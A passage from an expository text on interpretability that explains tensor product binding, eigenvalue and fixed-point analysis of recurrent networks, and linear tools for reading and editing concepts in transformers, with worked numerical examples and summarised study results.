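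Their main argument concerns what they call *systematicity*. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily know one sentence without the other, so knowing a language must be different from memorising a phrase book. They also thought that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle should be able to learn the reverse. Having both abilities is expected if the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, but is a coincidence if John-subject and John-object are unrelated features.

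Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts, though a network might implement a system of structured symbols. Their argument against unstructured lists of features is convincing, but it counts against networks in general only if a network's states can't have more structure than such a list.

### Binding a word to its role

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed a way to represent words and their roles in one state. Each word, or *filler*, has a vector, and so does each role. Multiplying every entry of a filler $f$ by every entry of its role $r$ binds the two and gives a table called the *tensor product*, written $f\otimes r$. The state for a sentence is the sum of these tables.

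Let "dog" be $(1,2)$ and "man" be $(3,1)$, and let the role of biter be $(1,0)$ and the role of bitten be $(1,1)$. Then "the dog bites the man" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

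and "the man bites the dog" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the two word vectors without roles would have given $(4,3)$ both times. This example omits the verb, which could have its own role. The network needs four units, one for each entry of the table.

To find out who bites, multiply the table by an *unbinding vector* that has an inner product of 1 with the biter role and 0 with the bitten role. Here that vector is $(1,-1)$, and

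$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},$$

which is "dog". The unbinding vector for the other role is $(0,1)$, which gives $(3,1)$, or "man". Smolensky proved that this works without error whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. Using a role vector itself as the probe works only if the roles are perpendicular. Multiplying by the biter role $(1,0)$, for example, gives $(4,3)$, which is the dog and the man added together. It is the same difference between coordinates and projections that separates reading directions from writing directions.

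One fixed matrix can also exchange the roles:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This turns "the dog bites the man" into "the man bites the dog", and it works for any two fillers. It is a linear map of the four activations, so a single linear layer can compute it.

In this scheme the two sentences have the same parts, so a network that can represent one has all it needs to represent the other. But a network doesn't have to use this scheme. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory was deeply mistaken if it even allowed for minds without systematicity, as tensor products do. Smolensky rejected the idea that such a network merely implements a symbolic program. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), he argues that symbols can describe the network's inputs and outputs even though no sequence of operations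 on symbols describes the steps between them.

### Several sentences in one state

Adding whole sentences brings back the problem with two clauses. Smolensky's example uses pairs of letters with the roles "first" and "second". The tables for *ab* and *cd* have the same sum as those for *ad* and *cb*, because both sums contain *a* and *c* in first place and *b* and *d* in second. One solution is to use more specific roles, such as "followed by *b*". For sentences, the role could be a tensor product of a verb and a position, giving "the one who loves" and "the one who hates".

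Another solution is to let a whole structure fill a role in a larger one. In 2012 Smolensky applied this to trees, such as those linguists draw for sentences. Building a tree and extracting a branch are then both linear maps, so a single matrix can perform many such operations in one step. But unlimited depth requires infinitely many dimensions, so a real network can represent deep trees only approximately.

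Real networks also have a limited number of linearly independent role vectors. If a network uses more roles than that, the fillers interfere with one another much as features in superposition do. Smolensky calculated that, with random role vectors of $N$ numbers, a state can hold about $\sqrt{\pi(N-1)/2}+1$ bindings before the expected interference is as large as the correct filler. This is 13 bindings for $N=100$ and 41 for $N=1{,}000$. He considered this estimate very conservative because it ignores that errors with opposite signs cancel.

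### Fillers and roles in trained networks

Smolensky designed tensor products by hand, which leaves open whether training produces anything like them. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested this with a method they call DISCOVER. They choose the fillers and roles for a set of inputs and fit the formula

$$h\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

to the network's states, learning the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$. (The sum is written out as a single list of numbers before $W$ multiplies it.) Then they replace the network's own state with the one from the formula and see whether the output is still correct.

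They found that the formula could replace the states of several kinds of small network that manipulate lists, with little or no change in behaviour. It also worked for seven language models. The most detailed study tested GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit roles. When they changed the role of "clever" in the state after "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

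Zhang and McCoy found that, for networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, the formula explained 94 per cent of the variance on average, and the networks gave the right output from the replaced states 99.97 per cent of the time. The unexplained 6 per cent evidently had almost no effect on the output. For the sentences about actors and chefs, the formula explained over 90 per cent of the variance in the embedding models but just 60-odd per cent in the language models. They recorded the language models' states at the full stop, and suggest that training doesn't specifically push that state to summarise the sentence.

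Their larger aim was to show that one structure explains several findings about networks:

- *Analogies.* Changing the second number in a list from 1 to 5 adds $(f_5-f_1)\otimes r_2$, transformed by $W$, whatever the other numbers are. This is why differences between states are parallel.
- *Probes.* A linear probe for a position unbinds that role and compares the result with the filler vectors. Probes calculated from the formula mostly matched trained ones, including at positions where the trained ones did badly.
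- *Sparse autoencoders.* An autoencoder with one hidden unit for each pair of a filler and a role explained 96 per cent of the variance on average, without any training of its own.
- *Activation patching.* This method copies a state from one prompt into the processing of another. Replacing the copied state with a calculated one had almost the same effect in three language models.

A good fit is limited evidence for fillers and roles. In the patching experiments, each filler vector had 128 numbers, but the sentences used only 82 different nouns and verbs. The filler vectors can therefore all be linearly independent, which lets $W$ send each pair of a word and a role to any vector. This makes the formula flexible enough to fit a network in which "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are unrelated, as in the repair that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. The fit does show that each word contributes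 separately to the state and that these contributions add up.

Combinations of concept and role that were left out of the fitting are a better test of the formula. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the network used an unrelated vector for each combination, sentences without this combination would give no information about it. Zhang and McCoy got a similar result in a smaller experiment.

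Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves and used the same pattern for every sentence. As in "the actor will see the chef", the subject is always the second word and the object is always the sixth. The role they call "subject" could therefore just be "second word", and distinguishing the two would require sentences with a more varied structure.

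## What do eigenvalues show about a recurrent network?

The formulas for fillers and roles describe a single state, but a recurrent network changes its state at every word. Elman's plots showed sentences as paths but gave no rule for predicting the next state from the current one. In a linear network, the eigenvectors of the weight matrix provide that rule. Trained recurrent networks are nonlinear, but a smooth nonlinear function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so researchers can use a separate matrix for each region. They mostly choose regions around points where the state hardly changes.

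### Finding the points

Let $F$ be the network's update, so that $h_{t+1}=F(h_t,x_t)$, and hold the input $x$ constant. A *fixed point* is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged. For a state a small displacement $\delta$ away,

$$F(h^*+\delta)\approx h^*+J\delta.$$

The *Jacobian* $J$ is a matrix with an entry for each pair of units, giving the rate at which one unit's new activation changes with the other's old one. Multiplying a small displacement from $h^*$ by $J$ gives approximately the displacement at the next step, just as multiplying a linear network's state by its weight matrix gives its next state.

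For example, a single unit with the update $h'=\tanh(2h)$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.958. At 0 the Jacobian is 2, so a displacement of 0.01 grows to about 0.02 and then 0.04. At the other two points it is 0.17, so displacements shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step. The unit stores one bit, because it settles at 0.958 or −0.958 depending on the sign of its starting value.

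Running this network would never reveal the fixed point at 0, because the state moves away from it. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find stable and unstable points alike by minimising half the squared size of the update:

$$q(h)=\tfrac12\lVert F(h)-h\rVert^2.$$

The search starts from many states that the network visits during its task. Its results include *slow points*, where $q$ is small, as well as fixed points, where $q=0$. The network still drifts at a slow point, so the linear approximation works only where the linear term is larger than both this drift and the nonlinear terms that the approximation leaves out. The drift dominates too close to the point and the nonlinear terms dominate too far from it, so the approximation can work in a ring around the point even if it fails at the centre.

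The analyst has to choose the largest value of $q$ that counts as slow enough. Sussillo and Barak accepted values up to $10^{-4}$ in one task. *JEDI* (2026), which infers dynamics from recordings of neural activity, used a tolerance of $10^{-15}$ for an artificial memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from the motor cortex.

### What an eigenvalue and its vectors mean

Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so $k$ steps multiply it by $\lambda^k$. The *time constant* $\tau=1/\lvert\ln\lvert\lambda\rvert\rvert$ is the number of steps a shrinking displacement takes to fall to 37 per cent of its original size.

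| Eigenvalue | Effect on a displacement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at each step, with a time constant of 1.4 steps |
| 0.99 | Shrinks by 1 per cent at each step, with a time constant of about 100 steps |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | Grows by 20 per cent at each step |
| −0.7 | Shrinks by 30 per cent and changes sides at each step |
| Complex, size 0.99, angle 36° | Circles the fixed point every ten steps while slowly shrinking |

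A fixed point is stable if all its eigenvalues have a size below 1, and *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) calls it marginally stable if some have a size of exactly 1. The angle of a complex eigenvalue gives the frequency of the oscillation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses this to check whether the fastest-growing oscillation near a fixed point falls in the expected frequency band. The same study also runs the network without input and measures the rhythm it produces, because the linear prediction alone isn't enough.

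Each eigenvalue has two eigenvectors. The *right eigenvector* $r$ satisfies $Jr=\lambda r$ and is the kind used so far. The *left eigenvector* $\ell$ satisfies $\ell^\top J=\lambda\ell^\top$. If $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors, scaled so that $\ell\cdot r=1$ for each pair, then an input that shifts the state by $v$ has this effect $k$ steps later:

$$J^kv=\sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(\ell_a\cdot v)\,r_a.$$

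Each term of the sum is a *mode*. The left eigenvector sets how much of the input enters the mode, the eigenvalue sets how much of that remains, and the right eigenvector sets the pattern in which it appears.

The linear network with concepts A and B and weights $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.3,0.7)$ has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.6. The eigenvalue of 1 has right eigenvector $(1,1)$ and left eigenvector $(0.75,0.25)$. An input's dot product with the left eigenvector gives the multiple of $(1,1)$ that remains in the network permanently. This is 0.75 for an input of $(1,0)$, 0.25 for $(0,1)$, and 0 for $(1,-3)$.

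Here too, reading and writing use different directions, the left eigenvector as a probe and the right one as a displacement. Reading along the left eigenvector also answers Rueckl's objection for this network. The states $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both contained 1 of A, but the amounts of A then diverged. Their readings along $(0.75,0.25)$ stay at 1.5 and 0.5. In a linear network, each step multiplies the reading along a left eigenvector by its eigenvalue, whatever else the state contains.

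### Counting with two fixed points

A few eigenvalues can explain a lot about small networks that learn to count. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks, each with two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aaabbb". To predict the start of the next string, a network has to keep track of how many b's are still due. The 356 training strings had up to 11 a's. After two million training inputs, four networks could handle strings with 12 a's, and one could handle 18.

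Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose activation rose with each "a". In 1999, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman published an analysis that used the eigenvalues to explain the oscillation.

Each symbol acts as a constant input and has its own fixed point. While a's arrive, the state approaches a stable fixed point, and $n$ of them shrink the initial displacement $d$ to $\lambda_a^n d$. The first "b" moves the state close to an unstable fixed point, at a distance that depends on what is left of the displacement. Each "b" then multiplies this distance by $\lambda_b$. If the switch itself doesn't change the displacement, its size after $n$ b's is

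$$(\lambda_a\lambda_b)^n d.$$

If $\lambda_a\lambda_b = 1$, the displacement returns to its original size when the network has read as many b's as a's, and an output unit can detect this with a threshold.

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), an earlier report on this analysis, gives the main eigenvalues of four networks:

| Largest count learned | $\lambda_a$ | $\lambda_b$ | Product |
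|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two networks that count furthest have products close to 1. Their eigenvalues are negative, so the state changes sides at every symbol, which is the oscillation that Wiles and Elman saw. Even small deviations of the product from 1 limit how far a network can count. In the linear approximation, the last network's displacement would return to only 58 per cent of its original size after 25 a's and 25 b's.

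The report's second condition is that the fixed point for "a" should lie on the line along which states approach the fixed point for "b". Otherwise, switching from "a" to "b" would add an extra displacement in the direction in which displacements grow, and the network would miscount.

The same mechanism extends to strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes a network with two hidden units whose main eigenvalue is −0.725 for "a" and −1.34 for "c". The network has two eigenvalues for "b", −1.42 and −0.762. During the b's, the state moves away from the fixed point in one direction, which counts down the a's, and approaches it in another, which counts up for the c's. The "a" eigenvalue times the first "b" eigenvalue is 1.03, and the second "b" eigenvalue times the "c" eigenvalue is 1.02.

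This also explains why training kept losing the solution. After three million inputs, none of Wiles and Elman's 20 networks could count past 11. To count far, a network needs one eigenvalue slightly smaller than 1 in absolute value and another slightly larger. A fixed point changes from stable to unstable at an eigenvalue of −1, so near the solution a small change in the weights can radically change the network's behaviour. Wiles and colleagues report reaching a count of 49 with a method that kept a change only if it improved predictions.

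In these networks, each "a" shrinks the displacement by a constant factor and reverses its sign. The count therefore isn't represented as a direction, and a linear probe for the number of a's would do badly. Wiles and Elman also point out that, during the b's, the state encodes how many b's are still to come but not the current count.

### Switches, rhythms and running averages

Sussillo and Barak tested their method on three tasks with larger networks. Their networks run in continuous time, where an eigenvalue of 0 means a displacement persists and one with a positive real part means it grows.

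A network of 1,000 units was trained to store three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were *saddles*, with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. States approach a saddle from most directions and leave along one line, towards either of two memories. As Sussillo and Barak increased the strength of an input pulse from 0 to 1, the state passed closer to a saddle and then switched to the other memory. The saddles, which nobody had designed, evidently let the network switch between memories.

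The second network had 200 units and produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, depending on a constant input. The imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency in every case, even though the state circled at a distance from the fixed point, where a linear approximation might well have failed. On all 51 paths, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term.

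The third network had 100 units and output the average of the last two input pulses, so it had to store two numbers. It stored them using a sheet of slow points. At each of these points, two eigenvalues were close to zero and all the others corresponded to fast decay.

Sussillo and Barak then replaced this network with a series of linear systems, using whichever of 2,000 slow points was closest at each moment. When a new pulse arrived, the linear systems stored its value well but moved the previous value into the older position much less accurately. The mean squared errors were 0.0067 and 0.074, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses between roughly −1 and 1.

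### Adding up the sentiment of a review

Language is a harder test because a new word arrives at every step. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network on three datasets to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets.

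Two or three principal components explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the trained network's states. The states of untrained networks on the same reviews varied along many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training. A search with the input set to zero found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a single curve. The curve ran in roughly the same direction as the output weights, from negative to positive predictions.

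At each of these points, one mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words. The next two had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest faded faster. The average review was about 175 words long. Over that length, the slowest mode would keep 84 per cent of a word's effect, and a mode with a time constant of 100 words would keep 17 per cent.

A curve of nearly stable states like this is called a *line attractor*. After a disturbance, the state returns quickly to the curve, but it hardly moves along the curve unless an input word moves it. The right eigenvector of the slowest mode points along the curve, so the lasting effect of a word is a shift in that direction.

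To see which words push the state, let $J_x$ be the Jacobian for the input, which converts a word's vector $x$ into a shift of the state. Near one fixed point, let $s_t=\ell_1\cdot(h_t-h^*)$ be the state's reading along the left eigenvector of the slowest mode. Then

$$s_t\approx\lambda_1s_{t-1}+\ell_1\cdot J_xx_t.$$

The last term is the word's contribution. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words using a separate classifier that only counts words. The positive and negative words made contributions of opposite sign, and the neutral words' contributions were close to zero.

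This equation describes conceptual-level dynamics in Smolensky's sense. It tracks one quantity with a familiar meaning, the evidence so far that the review is positive, and predicts how each word changes it. The equation is approximate, but its error can be measured. The linear model at the nearest fixed point predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10 per cent of the state's length.

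Over many steps, the errors accumulated and the paths diverged. The linearised network classified whole reviews much worse than the original did. A linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the task doesn't explain the failure.

The slow mode preserves the error from each step, much as the two-unit network with a floor at zero preserved its first error. If every step added an error of the same size and sign, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 would accumulate about 160 times a single error over 175 words. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, the total would never exceed twice a single error.

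The equation also leaves out word order. This lowers accuracy only slightly on Yelp, where a classifier that only counts words was right 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 for the LSTM. On film reviews from IMDB, the word counter was slightly more accurate than all four types of network. But the contribution of "bad" should depend on the word before it, as in "not bad".

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor with one eigenvalue close to 1. Separate, faster-decaying modes stored information about a recent "extremely" or "not". Explaining context therefore requires more concepts, each with its own time constant.

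### Where one matrix stops working

The matrices can be inaccurate between fixed points. The single unit with the update $\tanh(2h)$ moves from 0.5 to 0.76, but the matrix for the fixed point at 0 gives 1, and the matrix for the one at 0.958 gives 0.88. Adding more points with their own matrices reduces such errors, but 2,000 matrices are not a short description of a network with 100 units.

A fixed point for one input is generally not a fixed point for another, which is why the counting networks needed a matrix for each symbol. A matrix for each word would be impractical with a vocabulary of thousands, so the sentiment analysis used zero input throughout and treated each word as a small push to the state. A word with a large effect can push the state out of the region where the matrix is accurate. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent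 neural network* (2025) avoids the problem of changing inputs in networks trained on memory tasks by analysing only the delays after a stimulus, when the input is constant.

Eigenvalues can also be misleading over short periods. Suppose the rows of a Jacobian are $(0.5,10)$ and $(0,0.4)$. Its eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.4, suggest rapid decay, yet the displacement $(0,1)$ becomes $(10,0.4)$ after one step and $(9,0.16)$ after two. The right eigenvectors lie along almost the same line, so the initial displacement is the sum of two long vectors that nearly cancel. They cancel less completely after the first step because they shrink at different rates.

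How far results carry over from one network to another is an empirical question. Eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can be compared across networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues likewise found line attractors in nearly all their networks, but a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

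Other tasks give less consistent results. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studied networks that classify requests by what the user wants, such as adding a song to a playlist. The number and type of fixed points depended on the network's parameters and on the type of recurrent unit. The endpoints of the paths showed more clearly what the networks had learned. With balanced training data, the paths for each type of request ended in a separate outer region of the state space, in the direction of that type's output weights. When some types were rare in the data, their regions became less distinct.

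### Looking for coordinates where the motion is linear

Another approach is to look for new coordinates in which one matrix works everywhere. Suppose a state has two numbers that change according to

$$x'=0.9x,\qquad y'=0.5y+x^2.$$

The square makes this nonlinear. If we add a third number, $z=x^2$, then $z'=0.81z$ and $y'=0.5y+z$. All three equations are now linear and exact at any distance from the fixed point. However, $z$ is a nonlinear function of the original state, so it isn't a direction in that state space.

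In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed that nonlinear dynamics always have a linear description of this kind, but it may need infinitely many functions of the state. The linear map on these functions is called the *Koopman operator*. In practice, researchers choose a finite set of functions and fit a matrix to them, so the result is again approximate.

*A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* (Naiman and Azencot, 2021) applies this to a network with 256 recurrent units trained on IMDB reviews. The paper expresses the network's states for 64 reviews in terms of principal components, then fits one matrix that predicts each state from the one before. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues have sizes above 0.99, with time constants of about 10,000, 285, 172 and 172 steps.

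Naiman and Azencot present this as a richer structure than the single line that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found two modes with time constants of about 100, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.99, and set them aside for simplicity. Naiman and Azencot interpret two of their modes as tracking positive words and the other two as tracking negative words. Another mode responded to phrases such as "not bad". The evidence for these labels comes partly from which words activate the modes in example reviews, and in one of those reviews a mode for positive words did not respond to "good".

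The fitted matrix reproduced over 99 per cent of the network's classifications, with a relative squared error of 0.095 in the states. Both figures come from predicting a single step from the network's true state, so they don't show that the matrix could process a whole review, which the Jacobian version failed to do. In a network with such slow modes, a rule that repeats the current state might also score well, so the fitted matrix should be compared with that baseline.

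The matrix has two further limitations. Because principal components are directions, this version has no curved coordinates like $z$ and amounts to linear regression of each state on the previous one. The fit also ignores the input word at each step, so its eigenvalues reflect both the network's memory and regularities in the reviews. The Jacobian method separates these by using $J$ for the state and $J_x$ for the word.

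Some researchers use Koopman's idea to build networks that are easier to analyse from the start. *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks* (2024) samples the hidden layers at random and solves for the final linear layers directly, giving a matrix whose modes can be inspected. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of units or data points, whichever is smaller. *SKOLR* (2025), a forecasting model, uses several linear recurrent networks side by side. All their eigenvalues have sizes below 1, so errors fade over time. One of these networks has many eigenvalues with sizes near 0.4, so the corresponding modes lose most of their information about an input after a single step.

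## How do concepts pass through the layers of a transformer?

A recurrent network repeats the same update, so the eigenvalues of one Jacobian can describe hundreds of steps. A transformer passes a state once through a few dozen layers, each with its own weights. Analysts therefore want to know how a concept in the state at one layer affects the state at a later layer. A single matrix that described this effect for every input would give the dynamics of concepts from layer to layer. Fixed matrices describe some of a transformer's operations exactly, but other operations change with the input.

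### The linear parts and the rest

Each layer adds a vector to a token's residual stream. If the stream starts at $h_0$ and layer $\ell$ adds $\Delta_\ell$, the final state is

$$h_L=h_0+\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_L.$$

A word's score is the inner product of the final state with the word's output vector, so the score also splits into one term per layer. Suppose the output vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome" is $(1,-1)$. If the stream starts at $(1,1)$ and two layers add $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$, the final state is $(4,3)$, and "Paris" scores 1 higher than "Rome". The first layer contributed 2 to this difference and the second contributed −1.

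What an attention head adds to token $i$ also has a linear form:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_OW_V h_j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the state of token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The matrix $W_V$ reads from token $j$'s state, and $W_O$ writes the result into the stream. The rest of the layer reads the stream with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, and writes the result back with another matrix.

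Three operations depend on the input in ways that no fixed matrix can reproduce:

- *Normalisation.* Layers read a copy of the stream divided by its length, so the state $(3,4)$ becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. If an earlier layer adds 8 to the second number, the copy becomes $(0.24,0.97)$. The reading on the first axis has fallen by more than half, although nothing changed there.
- *Attention shares.* The network computes $a_{ij}$ by multiplying two states together and exponentiating the result.
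- *Nonlinear units.* How much of its weighted sum a unit passes on depends on the sum itself.

### Pairs of directions in the weights

SVD splits a head's matrix $W_OW_V$ into pairs of directions. For each pair, the head measures how far the other token's state extends along the input direction, multiplies this by the singular value, and writes the result along the output direction. Suppose a pair has the input direction $(0.6,0.8)$, the output direction $(0.8,-0.6)$ and a singular value of 3. The state $(5,0)$ extends 3 along the input direction, so the head writes $9\times(0.8,-0.6)=(7.2,-5.4)$, multiplied by the attention share. The head writes nothing along this output direction for the state $(4,-3)$, because that state is perpendicular to the input direction.

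An attention head in LLaMA-2-7B passes on only 128 numbers from a stream of 4,096, so its effect can be split into at most 128 pairs, each with an input direction and an output direction. An analyst can try to label a pair by finding the words whose output vectors lie closest to its output direction.

The same method works for attention scores, because $q\cdot k=h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$. The rescaling that made cosines between keys arbitrary cancels in the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so it doesn't affect its SVD. Models that rotate queries and keys by position have a separate product for each distance between tokens.

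SVD of the weights doesn't account for which states occur. An input direction with a singular value of 10 contributes only 0.1 to the output if states extend 0.01 along it, while one with a singular value of 1 contributes 2 if they extend 2. SVD also returns perpendicular directions, so it can't separate features in superposition whose directions overlap.

### Turning a middle state into words

The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last step to a state from a middle layer, scoring it against the output vectors as if the remaining layers did nothing. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose the output vector for "bridge" is $(1,0)$ and the one for "river" is $(0,1)$, and a later layer moves the value on the first axis to the second. For the state $(1,0)$, the logit lens gives "bridge", but the model will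 output "river".

One remedy is to train an *affine map* (a matrix plus a constant vector) from each layer's states to the final states. Two groups did this in 2023. Like any regression, the map can rely on correlations in the data that the later layers don't use.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measured the network's own response with a *Jacobian lens*. For each prompt, a Jacobian matrix describes how a small change in a token's state at layer $\ell$ changes the final states of that token and all later ones. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, then scores $J_\ell h$ against the output vectors. In the example, it would correctly give "river". Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's usual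 effect on the output with its particular use in that prompt.

When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted, but in the middle layers the lens listed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway". The lists were mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switched to the next word of the output.

The lens lists words that a state would tend to promote in an average context, but the state may not promote them in the current one. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token in the vocabulary can express. Because there are more words than dimensions, a state can be broken down into words in more than one way, so Gurnee and colleagues consider only mixtures of a few words.

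### "Capital of" as one affine map

A map may be more accurate if it covers only one relation, such as "capital of" or "plays the instrument". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for an affine map for each relation. The map has to take $s$, the state of the subject's last token at a middle layer, to the final state from which the model predicts the next word. In "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is the state of "Davis" and the predicted word is "trumpet".

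Let $F(s)$ be that final state as the network computes it, and let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of $F$ at an example subject $s_i$. The approximation is

$$F(s)\approx\beta Ws+b,$$

where $W$ is the average of $J_i$ over eight examples and $b$ is the average of $F(s_i)-J_is_i$.

The factor $\beta$ corrects for $W$ underestimating the change from one subject to another. Along the path between two subjects, the true change was about 2.5 times what $W$ predicted for sports and 4.2 times for capitals. Hernandez and colleagues give normalisation as a reason. Any function that is flat near the examples and steep between them causes the same underestimate. For instance, the single unit with the update $\tanh(2h)$ has a slope of 0.17 at ±0.958, but its average slope between those points is 1.

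They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using only facts that the model got right. A map is *faithful* for a subject if it gives the same first token as the full network. Average faithfulness was 43 per cent with $\beta=1$ and 59 per cent with $\beta=2.25$. With $\beta=0$, the map ignores the subject and always gives the same answer. It still scored 17 per cent, which serves as a baseline for the other figures.

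The averages hide large differences between relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The table gives faithfulness as a percentage. The ranges for GPT-J cover different wordings of the prompt.

| Relation | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 84–87 | 88 |
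| Athlete to sport | 78–81 | 95 |
| Person to occupation | 41–46 | 71 |
| Company to chief executive | 6 or less | 5 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues also scored answers that were wrong, and they chose each relation's layer and $\beta$ using the same subjects they scored, which probably raises their figures. But the failure on chief executives is clear in both models, and GPT-J could correctly name dozens of them.

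Simpler maps did worse, including one that added the same vector to every subject, as word analogies do. A plausible reason is that the state for "France" holds the country's capital, language and currency together. A matrix can keep the capital and drop the rest, much as unbinding extracts one role from a tensor product, but adding a constant vector can't. The affine map also did much worse when it started from the subject's initial word vector, so the early layers must add most of the information it needs.

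Hernandez and colleagues used the maps to read facts that the model wasn't stating. They repeated a falsehood in the prompt, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", until the model almost always gave the false answer. The model's top answer was then correct 2 per cent of the time, while the map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the correct answer 54 per cent of the time.

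To edit a fact, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards, computing which change in the subject's state should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". This requires inverting $W$, and SVD shows why a full inverse fails. Suppose $W$ has singular values of 10 and 0.01, and the output change to be inverted consists of a desired change of 5 along the first output direction and an error of 0.1 along the second. The inverse divides each component by its singular value, giving a useful change of 0.5 and a spurious one of 10. They therefore kept only the larger singular values. Edits then produced the intended answer 81 per cent of the time on average, so they often worked even when the map predicted the network's answers poorly.

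A linear map may exist even when the Jacobian method fails to find one. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained probes instead of computing Jacobians, and found linear relations that the Jacobian method had missed. A probe used only the model's state for a sentence to predict the probabilities that the model would give to "past", "present" and "future" if asked for the sentence's tense. The probes' error was about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions where zero is a perfect match. A trained probe shows that the state contains the answer in linear form, but unlike the Jacobian, it doesn't show how the network responds to the state.

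### How often the words occur together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues looked in the training text for the cause of the differences. They counted how often about 10,000 subjects and objects occurred together in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. For GPT-J, they used counts from whole documents. They then measured how often an edit based on the affine map produced the intended answer for each relation.

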